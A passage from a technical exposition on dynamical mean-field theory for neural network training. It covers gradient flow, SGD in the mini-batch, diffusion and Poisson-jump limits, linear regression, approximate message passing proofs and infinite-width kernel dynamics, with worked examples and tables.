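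In the first equation, −G*(t)θ* is the part of the gradient that pulls the weight towards the teacher's. The force ξ(t) comes from accidental patterns in the finite data set. It is correlated over time because the same examples keep producing it, and its variance falls as 1/δ with more data. The terms with Γ and G_ℓ describe how a change in the weight feeds back on it through the training set. Changing one weight alters each of the n predictions by an amount of order 1/√d, and each altered prediction then changes the force on that same weight by another factor of 1/√d. These n small effects add up to order n/d, which does not vanish. Γ contains the immediate part of this feedback and G_ℓ the delayed part. The Γ term has the same form as a penalty on large weights, and Mignacco and colleagues describe it as a regularisation that the dynamics generate even when the loss contains no penalty.

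The system is self-consistent because the correlation and response functions determine the random paths, and averages over these paths must give back the same functions. For a network with K hidden units and fixed second-layer weights, θ(t) and r(t) become lists of K numbers and each function becomes a K-by-K matrix, but the structure stays the same.

Besides the overlaps, the solution predicts the histograms of the weights and training predictions at time t, which approach the distributions of θ(t) and r(t), respectively, as n and d grow with δ fixed. This convergence holds jointly for any fixed list of times, so the solution predicts, for example, the fraction of weights that change sign between t = 1 and t = 2. Celentano and colleagues proved this for gradient flow using approximate message passing.

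### Solving the equations on a computer

The unknowns are functions, and the usual method finds them by repeated guessing. Nishiyama and Imaizumi divide time into steps of 0.05 and start from a random guess for C_θ and G_θ. They then repeat three operations:

1. Simulate 8,000 random paths of r(t), together with their derivatives, and average over them to estimate C_ℓ, G_ℓ and Γ.
2. Use these estimates to simulate 8,000 paths of θ(t), and average again to get new versions of C_θ and G_θ.
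3. Mix 80% of the new versions with 20% of the old ones, which damps oscillations between rounds.

In their experiments, the functions stopped changing after around ten rounds. If the only penalty is proportional to the squared weights, the equation for θ(t) is linear, and Fan and Wang solve that half of the loop analytically instead of simulating it. For linear regression, the other half is linear as well.

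The computation needed to solve these equations does not depend on d, but it grows quickly with the length of the run because the correlation and response functions each depend on two times. With N time steps, each function is a table of N² numbers. Computing the derivative of each later ℓ with respect to each earlier ω along one path takes about N³/6 operations, since every pair of times needs a sum over the steps between them. Up to t = 10 with steps of 0.05, N is 200, each table has 40,000 entries, and the derivatives take about 1.3 million operations per path, or 11 billion for 8,000 paths. Up to t = 100 with the same step size, each table has 4 million entries and the derivatives take a thousand times as many operations. The online equations need only the current overlaps, so the computation they require grows in proportion to N.

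### Mini-batches as a fixed fraction of the data

The system above describes full-batch training, and mini-batches add a random choice of examples. Mignacco and colleagues studied this for a single-layer classifier on clusters of Gaussian points. In one version, two clusters have opposite labels and a straight boundary can separate them. In the other, a central cluster has one label and two outer clusters have the other, which makes the loss non-convex. To model mini-batches, they multiply each example's loss derivative in the equation for the typical prediction by a variable that is 1 while the example is in the batch and 0 otherwise.

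Ordinary SGD chooses a new batch at every step. As the step size goes to zero, the variable that records whether an example is in the batch would switch infinitely often in any interval of time, so it has no limiting path. Mignacco and colleagues introduced persistent SGD to solve this. An example enters the batch at rate 1/τ₀ and leaves it at rate (1 − b)/(bτ₀), where b is the average fraction of the data in the batch and τ₀ sets the time scale. With b = 0.1 and τ₀ = 1, an example stays outside the batch for one unit of time on average and then inside it for about 0.11. Using heuristic methods from physics, they found that a finite batch can lower the test error by regularising the model and preventing overfitting.

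Gerbelot and colleagues later proved equations of this kind for ordinary SGD that are exact in the high-dimensional limit at any fixed step size. Time is counted in whole steps, sums replace the integrals, and each example enters each batch independently with probability b. The result also covers momentum methods, which add part of the previous update to the current one, as well as training with added Gaussian noise and data with correlated features. However, batch size scales with the dataset, so with a million examples and b = 0.01, a batch contains about 10,000 examples.

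### Small batches as a diffusion

With small batches, one epoch consists of many steps that each change the weights slightly, so a continuous-time description suits even ordinary SGD. Nishiyama and Imaizumi replace SGD with a diffusion, a continuous random process with Gaussian noise. They call it stochastic gradient flow, a name Mignacco and colleagues had used for the continuous-time limit of persistent SGD. Over a short interval, the weight changes under the diffusion have the same mean as under SGD and, to leading order, the same covariance. The noise strength depends only on τ = η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size.

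The noise changes the equation for the typical prediction to

r(t) = ω(t) − (1/δ) ∫₀ᵗ G_θ(t,s) ℓ(s) (ds + √(τδ) dB(s))

where B(s) is a Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. Without noise an example influences its own prediction at a steady rate, and with noise that rate fluctuates. The force ξ(t) also gains a component that is independent from one moment to the next. At τ = 0 the equations for gradient flow return.

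They tested the equations in the logistic regression experiment described earlier, with batches of 10. The label was the sign of the teacher's output after adding noise of variance 0.01, the training loss included a small penalty on large weights, and they varied the learning rate between runs to change τ. The predicted error curves agreed well with the averages of ten runs at every τ tested. The theorem does not cover this model because the sign function has no derivative at zero, so they rewrote the term that needed the derivative as an average that does not. The theorem is also limited for non-linear losses with noise, where they prove only that the equations have a solution up to some finite time.

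The experiment compares the equations for the diffusion with actual SGD runs. Nishiyama and Imaizumi expected the two to agree when τ is small, but note that the limits are not exactly the same.

### Small batches and Poisson jumps

Fan and Wang derived the limit of small-batch SGD itself. They measure time in epochs, and their theorem covers any fixed number of them. With a batch size of one, an epoch is n steps, and each step picks one of the n examples at random. As n grows, the number of times a given example is picked in an epoch approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1. About 37% of the examples are never picked, 37% are picked once, 18% twice and 8% more often. These proportions do not change with n, so the randomness in how often the algorithm uses each example remains in the high-dimensional limit.

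The typical prediction then obeys, for batch size one,

r(t) = ω(t) − η Σ G_θ(t,s) ℓ(s)

where the sum runs over the random times s at which the algorithm draws the example, and ℓ(s) uses the prediction just before the draw. At each draw the prediction jumps by −ηℓ, just as in the calculation for one example at the start of this section. The diffusion replaces these jumps by a continuous random motion with the same mean and variance.

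The two descriptions do not differ directly in the weights, because a typical weight receives small contributions from a very large number of examples, and their sum is Gaussian in either case. A single example's prediction, however, receives only a few large changes from the example's own draws, and their sum is not Gaussian.

The difference is visible in a simplified case, a linear model with η = 1 in which one example starts with an error of 1 and the other examples do not affect it. Under SGD, the error stays at 1 until the example is first drawn, then drops to 0. Under the diffusion, the error after one epoch is exp(−1.5 + b), where b is a standard Gaussian variable.

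| After one epoch | SGD | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Mean squared error | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Mean cubed error | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Examples with error above 0.5 | 37% | 21% |
| Examples with error above 1 | 0% | 7% |

The means and mean squares agree exactly, and everything else in the table differs. In linear regression, the functions C and G depend only on the mean and variance of the random driving process, so the diffusion gives the correct overlaps, training loss and test error, even at a large learning rate. With a non-linear model or a different loss, Γ and C_ℓ depend on the whole distribution of the predictions, so the mismatch affects the weights and, through them, the test error.

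Fan and Wang's simulations show both effects. In a linear model with 8,000 examples, 10,000 features and η = 0.8, the squared length of the weights, the overlap with the teacher and the training loss were nearly the same for SGD and the diffusion. The fraction of training predictions between −1 and 1 differed, which the theory also predicted.

They then trained two non-linear models of the same size at η = 3, using a loss that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. SGD and the diffusion each ran for four epochs, after which gradient flow continued from the final weights until it converged. With a tanh non-linearity, the two runs separated during the four epochs, but gradient flow brought the overlaps and lengths of their weight vectors back together, so the difference may have come from different fluctuations around similar minima. With a sine, the difference persisted.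 SGD ended with a higher overlap and a shorter weight vector than the diffusion, which suggests that the two had reached minima of different quality. The DMFT equations predicted the gaps, so they were not due to chance in individual runs.

The gap closes as the learning rate falls. In the tanh model, the diffusion was accurate at η = 0.5 and less accurate at 1.25 and 2.5. When η is very small and time is scaled by the learning rate, each example receives many tiny changes instead of a few large ones. The sum of these changes becomes predictable, and both processes approach gradient flow.

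Fan and Wang obtain the same limiting equations whether the batch size is one or grows as any power of n below 1, provided that the learning rate grows in proportion to the batch size. Simulations with a batch size of n^(1/3) agreed closely with those that used single examples. This fits the practical observation that SGD's behaviour often depends more on the ratio of learning rate to batch size than on the batch size itself. If the batch is a fixed fraction of the data, an epoch has only a fixed number of steps, and the discrete equations of Gerbelot and colleagues apply instead.

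The jumps also make the equations quicker to solve. Over four epochs with time steps of 0.05, computing each integral along a path of the diffusion takes a sum over up to 80 steps, compared with about four jumps for a path of the SGD equations.

### More data than the algorithm can revisit

When n is much larger than d, reuse is rare and the DMFT equations reduce to the online ones. The equations for the diffusion show how this happens. As δ goes to infinity, an example's influence on its own prediction vanishes, and r(t) = ω(t). The loss derivative at time t then depends on the prediction at time t alone, so the delayed response G_ℓ(t,s) is zero. Without a penalty on the weights, what remains is

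dθ = −(Γ(t) θ + G*(t) θ*) dt + √(τ E[ℓ²]) dW

where W is a Brownian motion. Multiplying by θ* or θ and averaging gives two equations for the overlaps:

dR/dt = −ΓR − G*P

dQ/dt = −2ΓQ − 2G*R + τ E[ℓ²]

Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables, turns ΓR + G*P into E[ℓ r*] and ΓQ + G*R into E[ℓ r]. This gives the pair of online equations for one student unit and one teacher unit, with the learning rate included in the unit of time. The E[ℓ²] term is the noise term that previously had the factor η².

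Fan and Wang obtain the same limit from the equations for SGD with Poisson jumps. In their simulations with d = 4,000, the overlap curves of multi-pass SGD approached the curve of online SGD as n/d increased from 0.5 to 20. Their derivation also extends the online theory to penalties that are not proportional to the squared weights. With such penalties, Q and R no longer form a closed system, and the theory has to follow the distribution of θ(t) instead.

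### Linear regression

For linear regression, the DMFT equations reduce to something much simpler at any ratio n/d. Let L(t) be the mean squared error on the training set and E(t) the mean squared error on new examples, both including label noise of variance σ². Nishiyama and Imaizumi show that, starting from zero weights,

L(t) = L₀(t) + τ ∫₀ᵗ H₂(t−s) L(s) ds

E(t) = E₀(t) + τ ∫₀ᵗ H₁(t−s) L(s) ds

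L₀ and E₀ are the errors under gradient flow and have explicit formulas. H₁ and H₂ are the averages of x·exp(−2xt) and x²·exp(−2xt) over the eigenvalues x of the data's covariance matrix. When d is large, these eigenvalues range from (1 − 1/√δ)² to (1 + 1/√δ)². At n = 2d, they range from 0.09 to 2.91, even though every feature has variance 1.

The first line is a Volterra equation, in which the current value of an unknown function depends on an integral over its past values. It replaces the two-time functions and the random paths with a single function of one time that is quick to compute. The integral in the equation is the accumulated effect of SGD noise. At each moment the noise is proportional to the training error, and H₂ describes how the effect of that noise fades as training continues. Paquette and colleagues had already derived equivalent equations in 2021 and 2025, using random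 matrix theory and a simplified diffusion called homogenised SGD.

As δ goes to infinity, every eigenvalue approaches 1, and H₁ and H₂ both become exp(−2t). Differentiating the Volterra equation then gives dL/dt = −2(L − σ²) + τL. Substituting e = L − σ² gives de/dt = −2e + τ(e + σ²), the online equation for linear regression with η = τ.

At finite δ the equations show what the online theory leaves out. If n is larger than d, the training error settles at

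L = σ²(1 − 1/δ)/(1 − τ/2)

and training diverges at τ = 2 for every δ, which is the same threshold as in online training with a batch size of one. The table gives the final errors for σ² = 0.1, a teacher whose squared weights average 1, and τ = 0.5 for SGD. They follow from letting t grow in the limiting equations.

| n/d | Gradient flow, training error | Gradient flow, test error | SGD, training error | SGD, test error |
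|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.067 | 0.217 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.141 |
| Infinite | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

The online equations give the last row for any data set size. With twice as many examples as features, they predict a test error of 0.133 for SGD, but the actual error is 0.217. They also do not predict that the training error falls to 0.067, which is below the noise in the labels. The training error can fall that low only because the student has fitted part of that noise.

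With half as many examples as features, the noise of SGD does not change the final result. The student eventually fits every training example exactly, so the noise disappears. SGD and gradient flow both start from zero weights and only add multiples of the training inputs to the weight vector. Only one such combination fits all the examples, so both algorithms end at the same weights, with a test error of 0.7.

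## How does state evolution prove the predictions?

The DMFT equations contain two Gaussian processes, the force ξ(t) on a typical weight and the prediction ω(t). When training reuses data, neither is obviously Gaussian, because the weights depend on the same random inputs that multiply them at every step. Many proofs handle this with approximate message passing (AMP), a family of algorithms that repeatedly multiply by one random matrix and subtract a correction that keeps the result close to signal plus Gaussian noise. State evolution is the recursion that predicts the signal and the noise at each step. Gradient descent doesn't subtract this correction, but a change of variables turns it into an AMP algorithm, and state evolution then gives the DMFT equations.

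### AMP on a noisy matrix

Feng, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2021), in *A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing*, introduce the method with the problem of finding a hidden vector in a noisy matrix. The data are a d × d matrix

A = (λ/d) v vᵀ + W

where v is an unknown vector whose d coordinates have mean square 1, and λ is the signal strength. W is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise, and its off-diagonal entries have variance 1/d. At d = 10,000 and λ = 2, the signal contributes about 0.0002 to a typical entry of A, and the noise about 0.01. No single entry reveals anything about v, but all of them together do.

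A classical approach is the power method, which multiplies a starting vector by A repeatedly, rescaling it each time, until it lines up with the leading eigenvector of A. AMP adds two ingredients:

v̂ₖ = gₖ(vₖ)

vₖ₊₁ = A v̂ₖ − bₖ v̂ₖ₋₁

The function gₖ acts on each coordinate separately and can use prior knowledge about v, such as the fact that most of its coordinates are zero. The term −bₖ v̂ₖ₋₁ is the Onsager correction, where bₖ is the average of the derivative gₖ′ over the d coordinates of vₖ.

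To see what goes wrong without the correction, remove the signal (λ = 0) and let g(x) = x, so that the algorithm only multiplies by the noise matrix. Start from a vector m with mean square 1. Coordinate j of Wm contains the term Wⱼᵢmᵢ. The next multiplication sends this back to coordinate i with another factor of Wᵢⱼ, and since W is symmetric, the total returned to coordinate i is

mᵢ · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ² ≈ mᵢ

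Each of the d terms in the sum is only about 1/d, but they all have the same sign, so W(Wm) is Gaussian noise plus a full copy of m. This feedback produces the Γ term in the DMFT equations.

If the algorithm used a fresh noise matrix at every step, no part of an earlier vector could return, and the mean square of the coordinates would stay at 1. With one fixed matrix and no correction, the mean square is 1, 2, 5 and 14 after the first four steps. Here b = 1, so AMP subtracts the previous vector, which keeps the mean square at 1 at every step. When g is non-linear, the returning signal passes through g, which multiplies it by the average slope bₖ, so the correction needs the coefficient bₖ.

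### The state-evolution recursion

Because the corrected iterates behave at each step as if the matrix were fresh, they are easy to predict. With a fresh W, the next iterate would be

vₖ₊₁ = λ (v·v̂ₖ/d) v + W v̂ₖ

The first term is a multiple of the signal. In the second, each coordinate is Gaussian, with a variance equal to the mean square of v̂ₖ. A typical coordinate of vₖ is therefore μₖV + σₖG, where V is a typical coordinate of v and G is an independent standard Gaussian variable. The two numbers follow the recursion

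μₖ₊₁ = λ E[V gₖ(μₖV + σₖG)]

σₖ₊₁² = E[gₖ(μₖV + σₖG)²]

With g(x) = x, the recursion becomes μₖ₊₁ = λμₖ and σₖ₊₁² = μₖ² + σₖ². If the coordinates of v have mean 0.3 and mean square 1, the all-ones vector has a normalised overlap of 0.3 with v and can serve as v̂₀. At λ = 2, the first step gives μ₁ = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and σ₁² = 1, and repeating the recursion gives the later values.

| Step k | Signal μₖ | Noise variance σₖ² | Normalised overlap with v |
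|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.80 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 8.56 | 0.85 |

The overlap is μₖ/√(μₖ² + σₖ²), and it approaches √(1 − 1/λ²) = 0.87. This limit is also the overlap between v and the leading eigenvector of A, according to a classical formula that Feng and colleagues quote. For λ below 1, both the limit and the eigenvector's overlap are zero. At λ = 0.8, with the same start, the overlap falls from 0.30 to 0.12 in four steps.

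With a better gₖ, the estimates are more accurate than the eigenvector. If every coordinate of v is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the most accurate choice is gₖ(x) = tanh(μₖx/σₖ²), which pushes each coordinate towards one of the two possible values. The all-ones vector is useless as a start for such a v, so Feng and colleagues begin from the leading eigenvector. At λ = 2, the estimates reach an overlap of 0.96 at the recursion's fixed point.

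The recursion is exact as d goes to infinity with the number of steps k fixed. It requires the functions gₖ to be Lipschitz, meaning that the change in output is at most a constant times the change in input. The basic theorem also requires a starting point independent of W.

### Why the correction works at every step

The argument about returning signals explains one step. For later steps, the iterates depend on W in a complicated way, and a proof has to show that the correction still removes everything that is not Gaussian. Erwin Bolthausen found a way to do this for an AMP algorithm from spin-glass theory and presented it at a workshop in 2009. Mohsen Bayati and Andrea Montanari extended his analysis to a general class of AMP algorithms in 2011.

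Their idea is to ask what the algorithm has learned about W so far. After one step from a starting vector m with mean square 1, it knows the product h = Wm and nothing else about the noise. Given m and h, a symmetric Gaussian matrix has the same distribution as

(h mᵀ + m hᵀ)/d − (m·h) m mᵀ/d² + P W̃ P

Here W̃ is a noise matrix independent of everything so far, and P removes the component of a vector along m. The other terms are known and ensure that multiplying m by the whole expression gives h.

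The next step multiplies W by the new estimate m′ = g(h). Substituting the expression above splits the product Wm′ into four pieces:

- (m·m′/d) h, a multiple of the previous iterate, which is already Gaussian
- (h·m′/d) m, a multiple of the starting vector, which is not Gaussian in general
- a term proportional to m·h/d, which has a typical size of √(2/d) and vanishes as d grows
- P W̃ P m′, fresh Gaussian noise

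The coefficient of the second piece, h·m′/d, is the average of h g(h) over the coordinates. The coordinates of h are close to standard Gaussian, so by Stein's lemma this average approaches the average of g′(h), which is the Onsager coefficient b. AMP subtracts b·m, so only the two Gaussian pieces remain. Their variances add up to the mean square of m′, which is the variance a fresh matrix would give.

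The proof is by induction. Step k + 1 conditions on all k earlier products, and the fresh noise acts only on the d − k dimensions they leave undetermined, or 9,990 when k = 10 and d = 10,000. Each step uses the Gaussian approximation from the steps before it, so their errors carry over, but these are negligible as long as the number of steps stays fixed while d grows.

The first of the four pieces makes successive iterates correlated, whereas they would be uncorrelated if each step used a fresh matrix. Bayati and Montanari's theorem therefore gives the covariances between all pairs of steps, and these become the correlation functions C_θ and C_ℓ in the proof of DMFT.

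### The theorem for gradient flow

Probabilists began to prove DMFT equations for spin glasses in the 1990s, but their methods relied on random thermal noise in the dynamics. Gradient flow has none. The AMP proof by Celentano and colleagues covers it, along with a wider class of flows that need not descend any loss. Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the inputs divided by √d, and let θ be the d × K matrix of weights, with one column per hidden unit. The flow is

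dθ/dt = −θ Λ(t) − (1/δ) Xᵀ ℓₜ(Xθ; z)

where z is the label noise, ℓₜ acts on each example separately, and Λ(t) is a K × K matrix that can describe a penalty on large weights. The theorem assumes the following:

- The entries of X, before the division by √d, are independent draws from one fixed distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and subgaussian tails, which are tails that fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's.
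- n and d go to infinity with n/d → δ, while K and the final time T stay fixed.
- ℓₜ and its first derivatives are Lipschitz in the predictions and in time, with constants that hold for every value of the noise. Λ(t) is symmetric, bounded and Lipschitz in time.
- The starting weights and the noise are independent of X, and their histograms converge as n and d grow, along with their mean squares.

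Under these conditions the DMFT equations have exactly one solution. The empirical distribution of the d weight paths from time 0 to T converges to the distribution of the typical path θ(t), and the empirical distribution of the n prediction paths, paired with their noise values, converges to the distribution of (r(t), z).

The convergence is weak and in probability. It covers averages of bounded continuous functions of the path, and so the histograms of the weights. It doesn't cover the mean square of the weights, because squares are unbounded. Among 10,000 weights, a single weight of 100 barely changes the histogram but adds 1 to the mean square. When the entries of X are Gaussian, Celentano and colleagues prove a stronger result that also covers functions with quadratic growth, and therefore the overlaps. Their theorem gives no rate at which the error vanishes, unlike the theorem of Goldt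 and colleagues for online SGD.

The smoothness condition excludes ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. It also excludes networks with squared units and a squared loss, because their gradients grow as the cube of the weighted sums.

### The proof in three stages

The proof first replaces the continuous flow with gradient descent at a small step size η. The root mean square difference per weight between the two shrinks to zero with η at every time up to T, uniformly in d. The same η therefore works as d grows, which keeps the number of steps fixed, as AMP theory requires. For example, T = 10 and η = 0.05 give 200 steps whether d is a thousand or a million.

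The second stage rewrites gradient descent as AMP. Without a penalty, step i computes the predictions rᵢ = Xθᵢ and then the new weights θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − (η/δ) Xᵀℓ(rᵢ). Neither rᵢ nor the gradient is Gaussian, because signals return through X just as they did through W. The change of variables adds the missing corrections:

ωᵢ = rᵢ + (1/δ) Σ a(i,j) ℓ(rⱼ), summing over j < i

ξᵢ = −(1/δ) Xᵀℓ(rᵢ) + Σ b(i,j) θⱼ, summing over j ≤ i

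The coefficient a(i,j) is the average derivative of θᵢ with respect to ξⱼ, and b(i,j) is the average derivative of ℓ(rᵢ) with respect to ωⱼ. These are Onsager coefficients. They form a sum over all earlier steps because the weights at step i depend on every earlier gradient, not only the latest. The variables ωᵢ and ξᵢ are the iterates of an AMP algorithm that alternates between multiplying by X and by Xᵀ, so state evolution shows that they are Gaussian in the limit and gives their covariances. Solving the two definitions for rᵢ and θᵢ₊₁ recovers gradient descent exactly:

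rᵢ = ωᵢ − (1/δ) Σ a(i,j) ℓ(rⱼ)

(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ)/η = ξᵢ − Σ b(i,j) θⱼ

These are the DMFT equations in discrete time. As η shrinks, a(i,j)/η becomes the response function G_θ, b(i,i) becomes the curvature Γ, and b(i,j)/η for j < i becomes G_ℓ. So the memory terms in DMFT are Onsager corrections, which remain in the dynamics because gradient descent does not subtract them.

When a teacher generates the labels, the proof needs one more step, because the labels depend on X and the theorem allows X to interact only with the weights. Celentano and colleagues append the teacher's weights to θ as extra columns that the flow never changes. The product Xθ then contains both the student's and the teacher's predictions, and the labels become a function of the teacher's predictions and independent noise. The extra columns produce the term G*(t)θ* in the equation for the typical weight.

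The last stage sends η to zero and must show that the discrete equations approach the continuous ones. The continuous equations define the loop that Nishiyama and Imaizumi run on a computer. Each round turns trial functions C_ℓ, G_ℓ and Γ into new versions, and a solution is a set of functions that a round leaves unchanged. If each round at least halves the distance between any two sets of trial functions, there is exactly one solution.

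Whether the distance halves depends on how one measures it. For example, for the equation dx/dt = x with x(0) = 1, the loop replaces a trial function x(t) by 1 + ∫₀ᵗ x(s) ds. If two trial functions differ by 1 at all times up to T = 10, they differ by 10 at time T after one round. But if the measure multiplies the difference at time t by exp(−2t), a difference of exp(2t) becomes at most exp(2t)/2 after one round, so the discounted distance at least halves. This works because an error at one time affects only later times. Celentano and colleagues prove the same for the DMFT loop with a sufficiently steep discount.

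Let D be the discounted distance between the solutions of the continuous and discrete equations. One round of the continuous loop at least halves this distance, and the discrete loop differs from the continuous one by a small amount ε(η). So D is at most D/2 + ε(η), and hence at most 2ε(η), which goes to zero with η. Removing the discount multiplies the bound by a factor that is exponential in T but does not depend on η or d, so for a fixed T the bound still goes to zero.

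Since the second stage works at any fixed step size, it also gives an exact limit for discrete-time gradient descent. The reduction to AMP applies to any method that uses the data only by multiplying by X and Xᵀ. Under suitable assumptions, AMP with the best choice of gₖ is the most accurate of these methods. Celentano and colleagues use this to explain why physicists who solved the DMFT equations for Langevin dynamics (gradient flow with added noise) had found it less accurate than the best AMP algorithm.

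### Features that are not Gaussian

The conditioning argument relies on the fact that, once the product of a Gaussian matrix with m is fixed, the rest of the matrix is still Gaussian and independent of that product. A matrix of coin flips, with entries ±1/√d, lacks this property, but state evolution still holds for it with the same recursion. This independence from the distribution of the entries is called universality.

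This is plausible because, in the limit, the size of the returning signal depends only on the variance of the entries. That size is a sum of d squared entries, which is exactly 1 for coin flips and 1 with a typical deviation of √(2/d) for Gaussian entries. Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari first proved universality for AMP with subgaussian entries in 2015, and Chen and Lam proved a more general version in 2021. Celentano and colleagues build on Chen and Lam's result, so their limit for gradient flow is also universal.

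Universality depends on the conditions on the weights. Suppose the teacher had a weight of √d on one feature and zero on all the others. Its weighted sum would then be a single feature value, which is ±1 for coin flips and Gaussian for Gaussian features, so the two cases would differ however large d is. The theorem excludes this teacher because the histogram of its weights converges to a spike at zero while their mean square stays at 1. Universality also requires the entries of X to be independent. For random matrices that have dependent entries but a distribution unchanged by rotations, Feng and colleagues list several variants of AMP with modified corrections.

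### Networks with more than two layers

The K columns in the gradient flow theorem can be the first-layer weights of a two-layer network with fixed second-layer weights. Deeper networks are harder to analyze because the later layers also change during training. *Precise Gradient Descent Training Dynamics for Finite-Width Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Han and Imaizumi, 2025) proves a state evolution for full-batch gradient descent on networks of any fixed width and depth. The result holds for labels from a single-index teacher, smooth activation functions, and independent subgaussian features.

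In such a network, only the first layer has a number of weights that grows with d. Each later layer is a small matrix, for example 4 × 4, and its gradient is an average over all n examples. So after any fixed number of steps, the later layers are close to deterministic matrices that state evolution predicts. The first-layer weights remain random, with a Gaussian distribution centered on a combination of the initial weights and the teacher's direction.

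The proof is difficult because the later layers depend on the predictions for all examples at once, whereas AMP functions must act on each example separately. Han and Imaizumi avoid this problem by working one step at a time. Once state evolution has determined the later layers at one step, they replace the actual matrices with the predicted ones. The next update of the first layer then acts on each example separately, so state evolution applies again. The Onsager coefficients become matrices with one row and one column per hidden unit.

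Han and Imaizumi's theorem bounds the error by a constant times d^(−1/c), where d is the number of features and c depends on the number of steps, the width and the depth. The bound can be weak. If c were 4, reducing the bound tenfold would take 10,000 times as many features. They expect that the true dependence is much better than their proof shows.

The theorem also has a practical use. Since the corrected predictions ω are distributed like predictions on new inputs, they can reveal the test error without any test data. Take linear regression with labels that are pure noise of variance 1, n = 2d examples and one gradient step from zero weights at η = 1. The prediction for a training example is then

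rᵢ = ½ yᵢ + ½ Σ (xᵢ·xⱼ/d) yⱼ, summing over j ≠ i

The first term, ½ yᵢ, comes from the example's own label, and the sum has variance 0.5. The training error is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which wrongly suggests that the model has learned something. The true test error is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the step has made the model worse than predicting zero, which gives an error of 1. The Onsager correction removes ½ yᵢ from the prediction, and the error computed from the corrected predictions matches the test error.

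For deep networks, Han and Imaizumi estimate the correction matrices from the training data alongside each gradient step. They correct the first-layer weighted sums, pass them through the later layers and compare the outputs with the training labels. This gives an estimate that converges to the true test error at every fixed step, even if training has not converged and the teacher's function is unknown. The estimate could therefore help decide when to stop training or which learning rate to use.

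## Do the predictions carry over to wide and deep networks?

In the theories described so far, the number of input features grows while each layer keeps a few hidden units. Practical networks have hundreds or thousands of units per layer. In another body of theory, the width grows instead. This is also called "mean-field theory", although it averages over something different.

### Two limits with one name

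In the DMFT of gradient flow, the d coordinates supply the average, and each weight feels the combined effect of a great many other weights and examples. In the infinite-width theory, the hidden units supply the average, and d can stay small. Take a two-layer network with N hidden units and an output scaled by 1/N:

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x)

The output doesn't depend on the order of the units. For large N it depends only on their distribution, the density ρ(a, w) of units with second-layer weight a and first-layer weights w. Huang and Deng give the equation that this density obeys under gradient flow:

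∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ)

When the loss is half the mean squared error, Ψ(a, w) = ⟨(f(x) − y) a σ(w·x)⟩. Ψ measures how much the loss would rise if slightly more units had the weights (a, w). Every unit moves downhill on Ψ, which changes as the units' movement changes f.

With the factor 1/N, each unit must move by an amount of order 1 to change the output by an amount of order 1. With the factor 1/√N, a shift of order 1/√N in every unit is enough, or about 0.01 at N = 10,000. The units then barely leave their starting points, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Researchers call this lazy training, and its fixed matrix of similarities between inputs is the neural tangent kernel. Learning features at infinite width requires the 1/N scaling.

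Arnaboldi and colleagues connect the large-d and large-width limits for online SGD, and the sizes of the individual updates show how this is possible. Suppose the student is f(x) = (1/K) Σₖ g(λₖ). One example then changes an overlap by about η/(Kd), and the gradient noise adds about η²/(K²d) to the squared lengths. If time advances by η/(Kd) per example, the noise term in the differential equation has the coefficient η/K. One unit of time takes Kd/η examples, so the randomness of single examples averages out if either K or d is large.

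| Width K | Dimension d | Examples per unit of time (η = 1) | Noise coefficient η/K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.001 |

The first row is the setting of Saad and Solla, where the noise remains. In the second row the noise almost disappears, leaving gradient flow on the population loss. The student's units now have about half a million overlaps with each other, but a distribution can replace them. If the inputs are isotropic and the initial weights have no preferred direction, then in the infinite-width limit the parts of the weight vectors outside the teacher's directions stay spread evenly over the remaining directions. For a teacher with M hidden directions, the theory then needs only the distribution, across units, of each unit's M overlaps with the teacher and the length of its part outside the teacher's directions.

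### Deep networks described by kernels

With more than one wide hidden layer, the units in one layer depend on those in the next, and a density of independent units is no longer enough. In 2022, Bordelon and Pehlevan, in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, solved this with a DMFT whose order parameters are kernels. Let φ be the activation function and h the pre-activation of a unit in layer ℓ. For examples μ and α and times t and s, the theory follows

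Φ_μα(t,s) = ⟨φ(h_μ(t)) φ(h_α(s))⟩

where the average runs over the units of the layer. A second kernel, G, is the same kind of average for the gradient signals g that backpropagation sends to the units. In the limit, all units in a layer behave as independent draws from one random process:

h_μ(t) = u_μ(t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σ_α [A_μα(t,s) − Δ_α(s) Φ_μα(t,s)] g_α(s) ds

Here u is a Gaussian process whose covariance is the kernel Φ of the layer below. The Φ and A inside the integral also belong to that layer. Δ_α is the network's output on example α minus the label, and A is a response function that arises because the forward and backward passes use the same weights. The backward signals obey an analogous equation, with the covariance coming from the layer above. As in the earlier DMFT, the path is a Gaussian part plus an integral over its own past, and averages over the path must reproduce the kernels.

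The constant γ₀ sets how strongly the network learns features. At γ₀ = 0 the integral disappears, the kernels stay at their initial values, and training is lazy. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve one case with γ₀ above zero almost by hand, a linear network with one hidden layer and training inputs that are orthogonal to one another. If y is the length of the vector of labels and D the length of the vector of errors, then

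dD/dt = −2 √(1 + γ₀²(y − D)²) · D

The square root is the strength of the feature kernel in the direction of the labels. With y = 1 and an output that starts at zero, cutting the error a hundredfold takes 2.30 units of time at γ₀ = 0 and 0.97 at γ₀ = 3. At γ₀ = 3, the kernel ends up 3.2 times as strong in that direction as it was at the start.

The limits considered so far differ in what they hold fixed:

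| Theory | Held fixed | Goes to infinity | Equations follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online SGD equations | Width, time | d | Overlaps |
| DMFT for reused data | Width, n/d, time | n and d | One typical weight and one typical prediction |
| Neuron distribution | d, time | Width | Density of hidden units |
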